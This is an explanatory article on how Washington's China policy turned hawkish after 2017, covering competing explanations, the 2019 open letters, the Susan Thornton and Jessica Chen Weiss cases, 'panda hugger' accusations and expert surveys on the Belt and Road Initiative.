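# Bipartisan China hawkishness in Washington and the social costs of dissent

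## How Washington's policy on China hardened after 2017

A China hawk favours a confrontational policy toward the Chinese government, while those who want a softer one are called doves, though few people in Washington accept that name. Between 2017 and 2024 American policy became more hawkish under presidents of both parties, and some people in Washington who wanted a softer line complained that saying so put their reputation, access or jobs at risk. President Trump has taken a softer line since 2025. Much of the argument takes place in think tanks, research institutes outside government that publish policy advice and whose staff often move into official posts when an administration changes. How the policy changed is much less disputed than how heavy the pressure on dissenters was, or whether it later shielded from criticism the claim that the United States must win an AI race with China.

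### What engagement was for

From the 1970s until about 2017, the dominant American policy toward China was engagement, which meant drawing the country into trade, international institutions and regular diplomacy. It began in 1972, when President Nixon opened relations with Beijing largely to gain a partner against the Soviet Union. In *Knowing the PRC*, the sociologist David McCourt quotes a former State Department official who rarely encountered the word "engagement" in the 1970s and 1980s. Officials began to use it often under President George H. W. Bush, who needed a new reason to stay close to Beijing once the Soviet threat had gone and the Chinese army had killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

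As trade grew, policy and business elites came to believe that economic integration would slowly but surely draw the Chinese Communist Party into the liberal international order. Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) likens this effect to a tractor beam. Expectations peaked in 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). Four years later, Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, was still urging China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in international society.

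Critics of engagement tend to judge it by a promise that China would become democratic, though it is disputed whether anyone made that promise. In *Knowledge Communities in US Foreign Policy Making*, a study of how the policy ended, McCourt (2022) finds that senior officials did link trade to liberalisation, above all when they needed votes in Congress for China's WTO entry, but that everyday policymaking did not depend on the link. J. Stapleton Roy, a former ambassador to Beijing, goes further and denies that there was ever a single "engagement" strategy that could have failed. Defenders like Roy prefer to ask what the alternative was, and whether the United States would be better off had it tried to contain China in the 1990s.

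McCourt distinguishes three meanings of "engagement": a set of policies (dialogues, military exchanges, trade terms), a frame, or hopeful story, that justified them, and a community of diplomats, scholars and business people who had built careers on both. Some of the policies survived 2017, but the frame did not, and the community lost most of its influence over government.

Washington had China sceptics long before 2017. As a condition of opening trade with China in 2000, Congress set up two commissions to monitor the country, one on human rights and one on the security effects of the economic relationship. In 2007 the journalist James Mann told the security commission that China might well be richer in 25 years and still an autocracy. Peter Navarro, later Trump's trade adviser, testified at the same hearing. The Pentagon also had sceptics, but the White House restrained them. When Defense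 Secretary Ashton Carter described China as a great-power competitor in May 2016, President Obama's staff told the department to stop using the phrase.

### From the 2017 strategy to the Select Committee

The Trump administration broke with earlier China policy on December 18, 2017, when it published its first National Security Strategy, the document in which a president sets out the main threats to the country and the plan for meeting them. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2017 National Security Strategy* explained to legislators that great-power rivalry had returned to the centre of the strategy. The administration called China and Russia "revisionist powers" and accused China of seeking "to displace the United States" in Asia, which The Times of Israel's *Trump slams China, Russia in America First security strategy* contrasted with Trump's friendliness toward Xi Jinping, China's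 leader. BusinessWorld's *Trump ‘America First’ national security strategy sees China, Russia as US rivals* found only one reference in the text to "strategic competitors", the term that would soon name the new policy, and it did not single out China. In the National Defense Strategy of January 2018, the Pentagon explicitly called China a strategic competitor and ranked competition between states above terrorism as the country's main security concern.

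That same month, the US Trade Representative stated that Washington had "erred" in supporting China's WTO entry. In February, Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, two Democrats and former officials who had worked on engagement, published "The China Reckoning" in *Foreign Affairs*. According to the summary in ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward China Due for a 'Reckoning'?*, the essay argued that administrations of both parties had overestimated their power to shape China. It said that economic liberalisation had not led to political openness and that Beijing had not accepted an American-led security order. In a passage reposted by the consulting firm WestExec, Campbell and Ratner wrote that policies built on those expectations "have failed to change China in the ways we intended or hoped." After this essay, it was hard to dismiss the critique of engagement as a Republican one.

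The trade war followed in July 2018, with tariffs on Chinese goods. Washington then imposed sanctions over Beijing's curbs on freedoms in Hong Kong and took measures against Chinese technology firms. By May 2020 the White House had fully set out its replacement policy, strategic competition, which treats China as a long-term rival in security, economics and technology.

Joe Biden did not reverse the harder policy. In May 2021 Campbell, now Biden's coordinator for the region, said that "the period that was broadly described as engagement has come to an end," a remark Cerny and Truex (2024) quote from press reports in *Under Pressure*. In October 2022 the administration sharply widened its controls on technology exports to Chinese semiconductor and AI companies, and House Republicans praised the move, according to The Diplomat's *The Pyrrhic Victory of a China Consensus*. Biden told Congress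 in February 2023, "Winning the competition with China should unite all of us." The Guardian reporters Greve and Gambino quoted that line alongside news that a new committee would soon hold its first hearing.

On January 10, 2023, the House of Representatives created what is usually called the House Select Committee on China to examine America's strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. *H. Res. 11* (2023) let the Speaker appoint up to sixteen members, at most seven of them after consulting the minority leader. Speaker Kevin McCarthy argued that America had spent decades welcoming China into the global system and that China had exported oppression and aggression in return, in remarks reported in Roll Call's *House finds bipartisan agreement on a China-focused committee* (2023). The House agreed by 365 votes to 65. Republicans voted 219 to 0 in favour and Democrats 146 to 65,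 according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 10, 2023* (2023).

Every vote against creating the select committee came from a Democrat, and close to a third of the Democrats who voted were opposed. Their reasons were not necessarily dovish. Judy Chu of California, then chair of the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus, conceded in a CAPAC (2023) statement that there were legitimate concerns about Beijing's actions. She voted no because she feared that hostile rhetoric might feed anti-Asian hatred at home and thought existing committees could do the work. Mike Thompson, also of California, explained in *Thompson Votes to Create Select Committee on Competition* (2023) that he shared her worry about anti-Asian hatred but voted yes.

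By 2024, Washington was arguing over how competition with China should end. Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, and Mike Gallagher, the first chairman of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, criticized the Biden administration for trying to manage the rivalry instead of trying to win it. When critics said this amounted to a policy of regime change, the two replied in The Washington Post (2024) that they had explicitly disavowed such a policy.

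Political scientists describe this kind of shift using the Overton window, the range of policies a person can propose without losing credibility. Cerny and Truex illustrate it with fifty imaginary foreign policy professionals, arranged by whether they favour partnership with China, engagement, strategic competition or a new Cold War. In the earlier period, engagement is at the centre of the window, partnership and competition are also acceptable, and only support for a new Cold War is outside it. In the later period, the window is narrower and has moved toward confrontation. Competition is now at the centre, support for a Cold War is acceptable, and engagement is outside the window. Half of the fifty are now outside it too, although their views have not changed. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why a change of policy can become a professional problem for people who supported the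 old one.

### The hawks' explanation: Washington learned

Hawks say Washington hardened its policy because it belatedly recognized what China's rulers were like. In their account, the United States tried engagement for forty years, and Beijing used the resulting market access and growth to build a military that could drive American forces out of the western Pacific, to shelter its own industries from foreign competitors, to coerce America's allies, and to tighten its grip at home. They find it odd that the old policy lasted so long.

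China's specific actions matter more to hawks than any theory of international relations. One leading critic of engagement told McCourt that nobody could believe China had nice intentions after it built seven islands in the South China Sea; the physical evidence "busted open the floodgate." A China scholar with military experience said that people in the Defense Department are not concerned with whether China is "really challenging the international order", because the weapons it is developing make sense only for use against the United States. Complaints about industrial policy also predated 2017. In late 2009 the heads of four American multinationals asked Obama to push back against discriminatory Chinese trade practices, but he declined, on advice that retaliation would cost more than the practices did.

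Hawks also cite the Party's repression at home as the best available evidence of how it will behave abroad. A Uyghur American fellow of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, makes this case from personal experience in The Hill's *Recognizing the Chinese Communist Party’s Brutality Is Not "Hysteria" or "Paranoia"*. The writer had not seen their mother for nearly nineteen years because the Chinese government would not let her leave. By then, two successive US administrations had recognised the mass detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the region of Xinjiang, as genocide. The writer argues that engagement had been tried, and that Xi grew more aggressive because aggression had brought him no consequences.

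Hawks also offer an explanation for why so many well-informed people missed this. Pottinger (2023), in *Congressional Testimony*, told the Select Committee that Xi and the Party are masters at disguising their intentions. Hawks reject the suggestion that Americans went looking for an enemy. When protesters at the same hearing held up signs reading "China is not our enemy", a columnist replied in The Washington Times' *China’s global supremacists* (2023) that China's Communist rulers regard America as their enemy.

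Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from people who were not originally hawks. Ratner, in War on the Rocks' *Jaw-Jaw*, said the mood changed because the gap between what people had expected of China and what they saw in its government at home and its conduct abroad had become too wide to overlook. The scholar David Shambaugh, long a member of the engagement camp, argued in a 2025 book that the rationale for engagement disappeared as Xi's China became more repressive at home and more revisionist abroad. Sergeant (2025), in *Book Review*, remarks that the book's story mirrors Shambaugh's own relationship with China.

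### McCourt's explanation: different people took charge

McCourt does not deny that China changed, but he argues that governments do not automatically update their views when the facts change. Someone who holds the new interpretation has to get into office. From 134 interviews with American China experts and former officials, conducted between late 2016 and early 2022, he concludes that the shift in policy was also a change of experts, with one group losing its connection to power and another gaining it.

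One of the three strands he traces is political. After Trump's election, people associated with engagement lost access to the White House and their critics gained it. The administration stopped consulting the main business lobbies, and it had few ties to mainstream Republican experts, about 150 of whom had signed a letter against Trump in March 2016. Navarro reportedly got his post after Trump's son-in-law found Navarro's book *Death by China* through an internet search. Officials in the FBI, the Pentagon and elsewhere could now pursue the harder line they had wanted for years. Earlier presidents had kept them, in one interviewee's phrase, "on a leash".

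Another strand is professional. The two camps disagreed about what counts as knowing China. The engagers prized language skills, years spent in the country, personal contacts and what they liked to call nuance. Their critics, many of them from the military and the intelligence services, thought those contacts had compromised the people who held them, and that nuance was a way of not looking at a threat. Once policymakers had settled that China was a threat, the engagers' skills were worth less. (Pottinger complicates the picture. He had reported from China as a journalist, and even engagers counted him as a real China hand.)

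The end of engagement also felt like vindication to some of its critics. "They mocked us," a retired intelligence officer told McCourt of the pro-engagement experts, who he said had called people like him uneducated while he was reading what the Chinese military wrote. On the other side, an interviewee described a former business-association leader who took the new consensus to mean that he had wasted his life.

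Even signing a report on China policy came to be seen as taking a side. In February 2017 a task force of China experts urged the new administration to be firmer with Beijing while continuing to engage with it. Twelve participants signed the report, including Campbell, and six declined, including Roy and Jeffrey Bader, who had been Obama's chief adviser on China. Some of the original participants took no part in the group's second report two years later. One prominent advocate of engagement compared people who took a middle position to roadkill.

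McCourt reads "The China Reckoning" the same way. A former State Department official told him that Campbell and Ratner really favored engagement and had exaggerated their case to position themselves and the Democratic Party for the next administration. This is one person's guess about their motives, and McCourt's own view is milder and more plausible. He thinks they believed what they wrote and that it was also useful to them.

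China's conduct explains the breadth of the turn much better than a professional feud does. Human rights advocates, defence planners and critics of free trade all moved the same way, though they had no common career interest. Several eminent former supporters of engagement, including Shambaugh, Winston Lord, Orville Schell and Jerome Cohen, turned sceptical so late in life that few of them can have been looking for a job. McCourt himself thinks Hillary Clinton would probably have hardened policy had she won in 2016.

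China's conduct explains the timing of the change less well. Washington did not rethink its policy after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996 or the Hainan island incident of 2001, when China held twenty-four American aviators. Obama kept the policy of engagement while China was building artificial islands. Hawks can fairly answer that China was much weaker in 1996, and that the attacks of September 11 diverted attention just as George W. Bush's administration was starting to shift. But unlike these points, McCourt's account explains why the change was so abrupt, and why Washington abandoned engagement entirely, along with its experts, when it could have amended the parts that had not worked.

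A Trump-era change of personnel cannot fully explain the harder policy, because Biden appointed advisers with more conventional backgrounds than Trump's and kept the policy. McCourt answers that the Democrats drew on experts who had reached similar views, but this does not explain why those experts had reached them. Messingschlager, reviewing the 2024 book in which McCourt extended the argument, warns that heavy reliance on interviews may lead him to overrate the experts and underrate larger structural forces. People who lost out professionally also have some reason to remember the change as a contest. Most likely, Beijing's behaviour gave Washington grounds for a harder policy, while the turnover determined when it arrived and how its opponents fared.

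### The charge of groupthink

The Select Committee held its first hearing in prime time on February 28, 2023. The four witnesses were Pottinger, former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, Chinese human rights advocate Tong Yi, and Scott Paul, head of a manufacturing alliance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Six takeaways from House China committee’s first prime-time hearing* (2023). Gallagher opened by warning of "an existential struggle over what life will look like in the twenty-first century," as quoted in The National Interest's *Deconstructing the Bipartisan Consensus on the China Threat*.

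In his column *Washington has succumbed to dangerous groupthink on China*, Fareed Zakaria, a CNN host and Washington Post columnist, described members of both parties trying to outdo one another in denouncing China and blaming it for every American problem, even unemployment, which was then at its lowest in more than fifty years. The scene reminded him of the 1950s, and he called Washington's consensus "a classic example of groupthink." The Diplomat's article cited as precedents the Tonkin Gulf Resolution of 1964, which widened the Vietnam War and which only two senators opposed, and the bipartisan vote of 2002 that authorised the invasion of Iraq.

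One hearing is weak evidence for such a large claim. Legislators on television, facing witnesses their own committee has invited, are performing for voters. Their speeches show what is safe to say in public, but very little about what they or their advisers argue over in private. The precedents are also less similar than they look, because 65 members had voted against creating the committee and nobody was authorising a war. Derek Scissors, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, doubted that the consensus would even produce much policy. In a comment that appears in China Heritage's *Xi Jinping’s Empire of Tedium*, he wrote that the consensus was "to rant and rave" and avoid anything that might have adverse consequences.

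Despite the slogans, politicians and experts disagreed about much of China policy. Brookings' *Questioning the presumption of a US “consensus” on China policy* acknowledges that both parties see China as the foremost geopolitical competitor, but says they and their experts disagree about whether Chinese power is peaking, whether past policy was a mistake, whether to revoke normal trade relations, and whether to promise outright to defend Taiwan. McCourt sorts the experts of the early 2020s into four camps: engagers; strategic competitors; "New Cold Warriors", who regard China as an enemy; and a younger group of "Competitive Coexisters", who accept that the relationship is competitive but look for ways to keep cooperating. Later surveys of foreign policy professionals also found a wide range of views.

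McCourt therefore thinks Zakaria chose the wrong word. Groupthink, as the psychologist Irving Janis defined it, occurs in small decision-making groups whose members hold back objections to stay united, whereas Washington's policy world is sprawling and quarrelsome. In *Washington is Suffering from Policy Capture, Not Groupthink, on China*, published in The National Interest, he proposes the term "policy capture" instead: people with one view took the positions of authority, and those who wanted to revive engagement were "at most, politely tolerated." A devil's advocate can help a group that has drifted into agreement, but is of little use against officials who want the policy they have. Under policy capture, experts remain free to object, but their objections change nothing. The two conditions can still reinforce each other, since someone who hopes for a government post and sees which camp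 gets the posts has a reason to keep an objection quiet.

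## "Panda hugger" and the charge of being soft on China

Dissenters were tolerated, but not always politely. Since at least 2000, hawks have called people they think too friendly to China "panda huggers", and the label became more damaging once the people using it had influence in the White House. It covers complaints ranging from bad judgement to disloyalty. People given the label have also fared differently. One diplomat lost a senior post, while a professor who attacked the new consensus in print became well known for it and now holds a named chair.

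### Where the labels came from

Word Spy's *panda-hugger*, an online dictionary entry, lists no use earlier than a Washington Post article of February 22, 2000, and suggests that the word imitates "tree-hugger". The article was about the "Blue Team", a loose alliance of congressional aides, think tank fellows, conservative journalists and lobbyists for Taiwan who thought a rising China endangered the United States. Its members called their opponents the "Red Team", "panda-huggers" and "the Relationship Police", according to a version of the article reposted by the sociologist Bruce Podobnik (2000) in *China Concerns*, so they were evidently using the word before any reporter wrote it down. The complaint behind the word is older. Washington Examiner's *The Anti-China Lobby Grows* (1997) describes a rich and influential "pro-China lobby" with little public support.

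"Dragon slayer" is harder to date. According to a Brookings Institution paper, observers of George W. Bush's new administration sorted the whole field into dragon slayers and panda huggers. An International Herald Tribune article excerpted by China Digital Times defined both terms during his second term. The pairing was never even-handed, since "dragon slayer" implies heroism. It also didn't follow party lines. Early in Bush's presidency, Time identified both "China-bashers" and "panda-huggers" among Republicans, and the "panda-huggers" were the party's pro-business wing.

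In January 2006 Robert Zoellick, the Bush official who had urged China to become a responsible stakeholder, posed in Chengdu holding a baby panda. In the Heritage Foundation's *Revenge of the Panda Hugger* (2006), the former diplomat John Tkacik wrote that Washington's China sceptics first reacted with "horror". Tkacik explained that Zoellick had once advised the World Wildlife Fund and that his wife had wanted the picture. He also thought Bush's China policy was in fact getting tougher.

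In those years the people called panda huggers were still in charge, so the name could hardly keep someone out of government. During Obama's presidency, Michael Pillsbury, a veteran Pentagon specialist on China, estimated that about 85 percent of China specialists favoured partnership, down from 95 percent, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Panda War*. After 2017 the name could keep someone out of government. At a 2022 reception for the fiftieth anniversary of the first pandas' arrival in Washington, China's ambassador, Qin Gang, remarked that panda huggers were sadly "endangered". The South China Morning Post's *China sends pandas abroad as envoys of goodwill but locks out ‘panda-huggers’* put part of the blame on Beijing, whose pressure on foreign scholars had often alienated the moderates among them.

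### Naive, fond or disloyal

People who use the label may mean that someone is naive about China, fond of it, or working for it. Each accusation needs different evidence.

Calling someone naive about China questions their competence. It implies that they misread Beijing before and will misread it again. The charge can be fair, because a forecaster's record is a reason to trust or distrust the next forecast. But someone who was wrong about China's entry into the WTO may still be right that a tariff is a bad idea.

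The charge of fondness is harder to answer, because facts about China can't prove how an American feels about it. Susan Thornton, a retired diplomat, told Toosi (2019) in the Politico article *When paradigms die*, "I'm not romantic about China. I'm not romantic about anything." She was defending her temperament when the argument should have been about policy.

Disloyalty is the most damaging charge. A listener who believes that a speaker is in Beijing's pay has no reason to consider the argument, and a persuasive argument only looks like better propaganda. The accused must also prove a negative. An accuser can use words such as "apologist" and "pro-China" to hint at disloyalty, then claim to have meant only naivety if anyone objects.

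McCourt (2020) found in *The End of Engagement* that even asking for nuance had become politicised. He first wanted to call one group of younger experts "new engagers", but they begged him not to, and he calls them "competitive coexisters" instead.

### The two letters of July 2019

On July 3, 2019, The Washington Post published *China is not an enemy* (Fravel, Roy and colleagues, 2019), an open letter to Trump and Congress. Taylor Fravel of MIT, the former ambassador Stapleton Roy, Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment, Ezra Vogel of Harvard, and Thornton wrote the letter. About a hundred scholars, former officials, military officers and business people signed it, and the number of signatories later passed 200, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

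The letter was milder than its title. Its signatories found Beijing's recent behaviour troubling and wanted a strong response, but they thought American actions were also damaging the relationship. They denied that China was an existential threat that the United States had to confront in every sphere, and cited their number as evidence that Washington had no single consensus for an adversarial stance. Li Cheng of Brookings, who signed, said in Caixin's *‘China is Not an Enemy,’ Says Open Letter* (2019) that some signatories were pro-China and others more critical.

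The reaction included both arguments and insults. The China Project's *Is China the enemy?* complained that nobody in Washington or on Twitter could suggest a softer line "without being accused of being on the Chinese Communist Party payroll", but it quoted no such accusation, so readers cannot tell how common or serious these were. It also linked to critics who addressed the substance, including the journalist John Pomfret, who objected that blaming Trump for the crisis treated China as if it had no part in it.

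Bill Gertz, a national security columnist, was more personal in The Washington Times (2019). He called the signatories "pro-China" and their preferred policies "appeasement-oriented", and suggested that Thornton wanted "a bit of revenge" for losing a promotion. He also reported that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman had praised the letter. The column included some ordinary criticism too, such as the complaint that the signatories had played down China's military build-up. The letter's supporters could be rude as well. Swaine, its main author, called the White House's picture of China's economic conduct "fundamentally cartoonish" in The China Project's *Michael Swaine on the ‘China is not an enemy’ open letter*, and the same outlet referred to the people behind the rival letter as Neanderthals.

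James Fanell, a retired navy captain and former intelligence director for the Pacific Fleet, wrote that rival letter. "Stay the Course" had 130 signatories when the Washington Free Beacon's *Open Letter to President Trump Urges Him to Stay the Course* (2019) reported on it. Fanell told Toosi that administrations of both parties had followed the first group's advice for more than thirty years, and that China had become a much graver threat "with our help!" Some of the signatories who made this charge of naivety had good reason to. Yang Jianli, an exiled democracy activist, said in NTD's *美国130人联署 敦促川普对中共强硬公开信全文* (2019) that China had not moved in the direction the "panda huggers" imagined and that repression had worsened under Xi.

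Nobody told Toosi that they knew of being barred from jobs or parties for joining the dispute, though people who never get a call about a job rarely find out why. Philip Gordon, a former Obama official who had signed the first letter, said of the political mood that "there's no upside to arguing for engaging China. There's just a downside." Yet Gordon later became national security adviser to Vice President Kamala Harris, and Jessica Chen Weiss, another signatory, spent a year advising Biden's State Department, so signing was evidently not disqualifying, at least among Democrats. Fear was also not the only reason people declined to sign. Many younger China specialists told Toosi that they found the first letter too nostalgic, and many of them also dismissed the second as the work of hard-liners who did not understand the relationship.

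### Susan Thornton's nomination

Thornton's is the clearest documented case of a lost job, though not a simple one. She was a career diplomat who had been acting head of the State Department's East Asia bureau since early 2017. That December, Trump nominated her to run it permanently as assistant secretary of state. Rex Tillerson, the secretary of state, sponsored her. Her opponents included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Republican senators Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton.

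Trump fired Tillerson on March 13, 2018. Two days later Rubio tweeted that the post Thornton had been nominated for should go to someone who understood the need to rebalance relations with China, support Taiwan and defend human rights. On May 17 he promised to do all he could to stop her confirmation, this time saying that she was in Tokyo telling people North Korea might keep some of its nuclear weapons. RedState (2018) reproduced both tweets. That night Bannon wrote to a reporter, "Rubio and Bannon unite," according to The National Interest's *Steve Bannon's War On Susan Thornton Is Back On* (2018). The reporter pointed out that the two men disagreed about North Korea, where Bannon opposed military action. Thornton retired at the end of July, after more than twenty-five years in the Foreign Service.

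The Washington Free Beacon's *Controversial State Department Nominee Retiring* contains Rubio's fullest explanation. He accused the nominee of undermining Taiwan, playing down human rights abuses, "favoring smooth relations with Beijing" and evading senators' questions. He also objected to her decision to remove Taiwan's flag from two State Department websites.

The charge of evasion concerned an episode in May 2017. Chinese security officials had come to New York, in breach of their visas, to press an exiled billionaire to go home, and the FBI wanted to arrest them. The administration called off the arrests after a conference call among several agencies. At her hearing, Thornton first said she was unsure whether she had taken part in the decision, then said she did not recall. Two months later she wrote that she had been abroad, had missed the call and had not known about it. At the hearing,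 however, she had told the senators that she was aware of the conversations going on at the time.

Those answers are hard to reconcile, but a bad memory would explain them about as well as deceit would. Gertz later wrote that she "was found to have misled the Senate" without saying who had found it. An editor's note on one of his articles about her, *Controversial State Department Nominee In Trouble*, discloses that the Free Beacon asked him to resign over an undisclosed financial transaction involving someone he had covered.

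Daniel Larison, a critic of hawkish foreign policy, wrote in The American Conservative that the administration kept rejecting knowledgeable people because they were not hawkish enough. That fairly describes Rubio's objections, most of which were about policy. But senators are entitled to reject a nominee whose policies they oppose, and Rubio did not claim in his published reasons that she served Beijing. The loss of her sponsor and the dispute over North Korea also hurt her. Other diplomats may not have made these distinctions. They had seen a reputation for softness on China help end the career of a colleague whom the president had nominated.

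### Jessica Chen Weiss and the suspicion of Chinese Americans

Weiss, then a professor at Cornell, published "The China Trap" in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2022, after her year at the State Department. She argued that Washington had come to treat all its dealings with China as zero-sum, and that both governments were caught in a spiral of action and reaction. She said she wrote partly to help officials who privately wanted a more measured policy but found it hard to argue for one. The journalist Ian Johnson profiled her for *The New Yorker* that December, in "A Professor Who Challenges the Washington Consensus on China". Thornton told him that Weiss was "extremely brave".

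Attacks on Weiss that match the description are hard to find. The one critic in Johnson's profile, Andrew Erickson of the Naval War College, answered her on the merits. He saw no sign that Beijing would reciprocate, and cited its refusal to hold meaningful talks on arms control. The essay did not hurt her career either. She was invited to conferences, Prospect magazine named her one of its top thinkers for 2024, and she became the David M. Lampton Professor of China Studies, according to Columbia University CWP's *CWP alum Jessica Chen Weiss on the Sinica Podcast*. It probably helped that dissenters were scarce. Larison (2022), in *Challenging the Groupthink on China*, called her a relatively rare dissenter, and editors and conference organisers need someone to argue the other side. An academic with a secure job can also take risks that a think tank analyst hoping for a government post cannot.

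But Weiss, whose mother is Chinese American, took precautions. "I don't want to become roadkill," she told Johnson. She kept her arguments as factual as she could and limited her use of social media, because she had seen people accuse other Asian Americans of dual loyalty. She did not feel that she herself was a victim of racism.

Accusations of disloyalty are harder for Chinese American experts to escape. A white former diplomat suspected of softness can recover by taking a harder line, but changing one's mind does not remove suspicion based on ancestry. The skills and ties that make an expert useful, such as fluent Chinese and relatives or friends in China, can also look like evidence of disloyalty. Susan Shirk, a China scholar and former official, told Toosi that she lacked confidence in the American body politic at a time of "so much racism, so much anti-immigration sentiment". The FBI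 was then urging universities to monitor Chinese students more closely. Much of this testimony concerns what people feared or had seen happen to others, and it seldom names an accuser. It does show that a prominent scholar changed how she spoke in public, which is a harm even if nobody attacked her.

### Election campaigns

Politicians accuse each other of being soft on China more freely than experts do, and often drop the charge after the election. Bill Clinton ran for president denouncing the "Butchers of Beijing" and later embraced the idea of a strategic partnership with China. In 2000 George W. Bush campaigned against that partnership and called China a strategic competitor, but he too eventually adopted a policy of engagement. Gary Bauer, a conservative who sought the Republican nomination that year, said his attacks on China regularly drew a powerful response from voters. He did not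 win, and none of the four leading candidates took up the Blue Team's view.

Joe Biden's 2020 campaign shows how exposed candidates were by then to the charge of being soft on China. In May 2019 he told an Iowa audience that the Chinese were no competition for the United States, and critics in both parties objected that he was playing down the danger. The following spring, a group supporting Trump ran advertisements about "Beijing Biden". Biden's campaign ran an advertisement accusing Trump of having given in to the Chinese over the coronavirus. It did not defend a softer policy. Biden won despite the label, and his later policy may have reflected what he and his advisers believed. But Thornton thought the threat of such attacks still constrained him in office. She told Johnson that nuanced policy was impossible because "anything you do will be ammunition for the other side."

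### The purge of the 1950s

Some of the veterans Toosi interviewed feared a new Red Scare, which had a precedent in their own profession. After the Communists won China's civil war in 1949, Republicans demanded to know who had "lost China", and suspicion fell on the State Department's specialists. John Service, John Paton Davies and several colleagues had reported during the Second World War that the Nationalist government was corrupt and that the Communists would probably outlast it. Their accusers took this forecast to mean that they wanted the Communists to win. The department dismissed Service in 1951, after a loyalty board found reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and Davies in 1954, though nobody ever proved either man disloyal. Watching America's *Panda-Huggers and Dragon-Slayers*, a translated commentary, retells this as dragon slayers banishing panda huggers overnight. Predictions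 about China are still taken as declarations of sympathy, but the process is different. In the 1950s official boards judged the loyalty of individual diplomats and could end their careers. The signatories of 2019 faced columnists and a rival letter, and Thornton lost a promotion after a public hearing, largely over policies she had helped to carry out.

### When scrutiny is fair

Hawks reply that questions about foreign money and contacts are legitimate because Beijing does recruit Americans. In 2019 Ron Hansen, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, pleaded guilty to trying to pass defence information to China, according to the Justice Department's *Former Defense Intelligence Officer Pleads Guilty to Attempted Espionage*. Hawks also resent the assumption that their questions come from prejudice. In Small Wars Journal's *The New China Lobby*, one insists that they are not "racists,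 bigots, or paranoid analysts".

Their strongest case is that of Ronald Montaperto, a National Defense University professor whom the Blue Team considered soft on China and one of the first people to complain about the insults. The 2000 article that introduced "panda-huggers" to newspaper readers quoted him as saying that debate had become "very personal and very political". Six years later he pleaded guilty to unlawfully keeping classified documents from his time at the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Times (2006) reported that, according to prosecutors, he had met two Chinese military intelligence officers sixty times and given them secret and top secret information. Montaperto maintained that he had been trying to obtain intelligence for the United States. The judge sentenced him to three months in prison and said the sentence was light partly because of letters from current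 and former intelligence and military officials.

Montaperto's critics had been right to worry about him, but some then went much further. The following year, The Washington Times (2007) called his prosecution a setback for a "network of pro-China specialists" engaged in a "coordinated effort" to play down Chinese military power. His guilt is not evidence of such a network. Many people with nothing to hide shared his opinions, and Pillsbury later estimated that they were the large majority of the field.

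Scrutiny starts with a specific tie that other people can check, such as a payment, an employer or a series of unreported meetings, and it can end up clearing the person. An accuser who instead infers the tie from the person's opinion is smearing them. Another test is whether the accuser would apply the same rule to hawks. The Blue Team included lobbyists for Taiwan, and readers were entitled to know that too. Even a proven tie is only a reason to trust a person's word less, and critics still have to answer the person's argument.

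By this test, the investigation of Montaperto and the senators' questions to Thornton about the cancelled arrests were both scrutiny. Accusing someone of being on the "payroll" without pointing to any payment is a smear. Praise from the Chinese Foreign Ministry proves nothing about the people who signed a letter, since Beijing can praise anyone it likes.

Lonnie Henley's case is harder to judge. He was the deputy national intelligence officer for East Asia and a close friend of Montaperto's. After the guilty plea, he e-mailed several hundred current and former officials to defend Montaperto and criticise the FBI's investigation. The Washington Times (2006) reported that his superiors put the e-mail under review. An intelligence agency has good reason to look into a senior official who defends a man who has just admitted passing secrets. But Henley's message was about whether the FBI had treated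 a friend fairly, and colleagues who saw the review could easily conclude that it was safer to say nothing.

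## What surveys show about agreement and pressure among experts

Two surveys give some evidence of what most experts think about China and how many feel pressed to sound tougher. The experiences of Susan Thornton, Jessica Chen Weiss and the letter writers of 2019 cannot show this, because they were prominent people. In December 2022 two scholars asked officials, researchers, professors and the public how threatening they found one large Chinese programme. In 2023 two other scholars asked several hundred people at think tanks about China policy, and required about half of them to give their names first. Opinions in both surveys varied much more than talk of a consensus suggests. About one in five of the think tank respondents said they or their colleagues had felt pressure over their views, but having to give a name did not make respondents as a whole answer more hawkishly.

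### How threatening is the Belt and Road?

In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) measured how much of a threat Americans saw in China by asking about the Belt and Road Initiative, which China launched in 2013 to build and finance railways, ports, pipelines and highways around the world. About 1,270 foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public rated, from 0 to 6, how far they agreed that the initiative threatened the national interest. The experts included 255 policymakers, who had held fairly senior posts under George W. Bush, Obama or Trump in his first term. Most of the other experts were academics, and 231 were think tank researchers.

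Policymakers were clearly the most worried. Their average was between 0.82 and 1.07 points higher than the averages of the other three groups, which lay close to the neutral middle of the scale. They were also the most divided by party. Republican policymakers scored 1.05 points above Democratic ones, while in the public the difference was only 0.28. If Washington had a bipartisan consensus that ordinary Americans did not share, the party gap should have been smallest among policymakers. (A one-point gap still leaves room for some agreement, since officials of both parties may have leaned toward seeing a threat.)

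Hawks would say that policymakers are more worried because they have read intelligence that others never see. McCourt's account of the policy turn suggests instead that governments began appointing people who already saw a threat, though many of these officials got their jobs years before the turn. The survey cannot show which explanation is right.

Scores also varied by specialism among think tank researchers. Self-described security experts scored about half a point higher than the rest, and East Asia experts scored 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than other experts. Lin and Ralston attribute these differences to training and think each kind of training can mislead. Security experts, who tend to reason from past European wars, may see a master plan in a programme also driven by Chinese firms' need for foreign markets. East Asia experts may get so absorbed in those details that they forget an uncoordinated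 programme can still bring Beijing influence. People may also choose a specialism that suits their existing views.

The survey also included an experiment on whether Beijing's statements could change these ratings. All respondents read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called concerns about the initiative overstated. Some then read one of three reasons, assigned at random: that China was waiving and restructuring African debts, that everyone including the United States could gain, or that American investment in Africa was no different. The news of debt relief lowered think tank researchers' ratings by half a point. The promise of mutual gain lowered ratings by a similar amount among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts. None of the three reasons reassured policymakers, and the comparison with American investment raised their ratings and the public's by about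 0.23 points.

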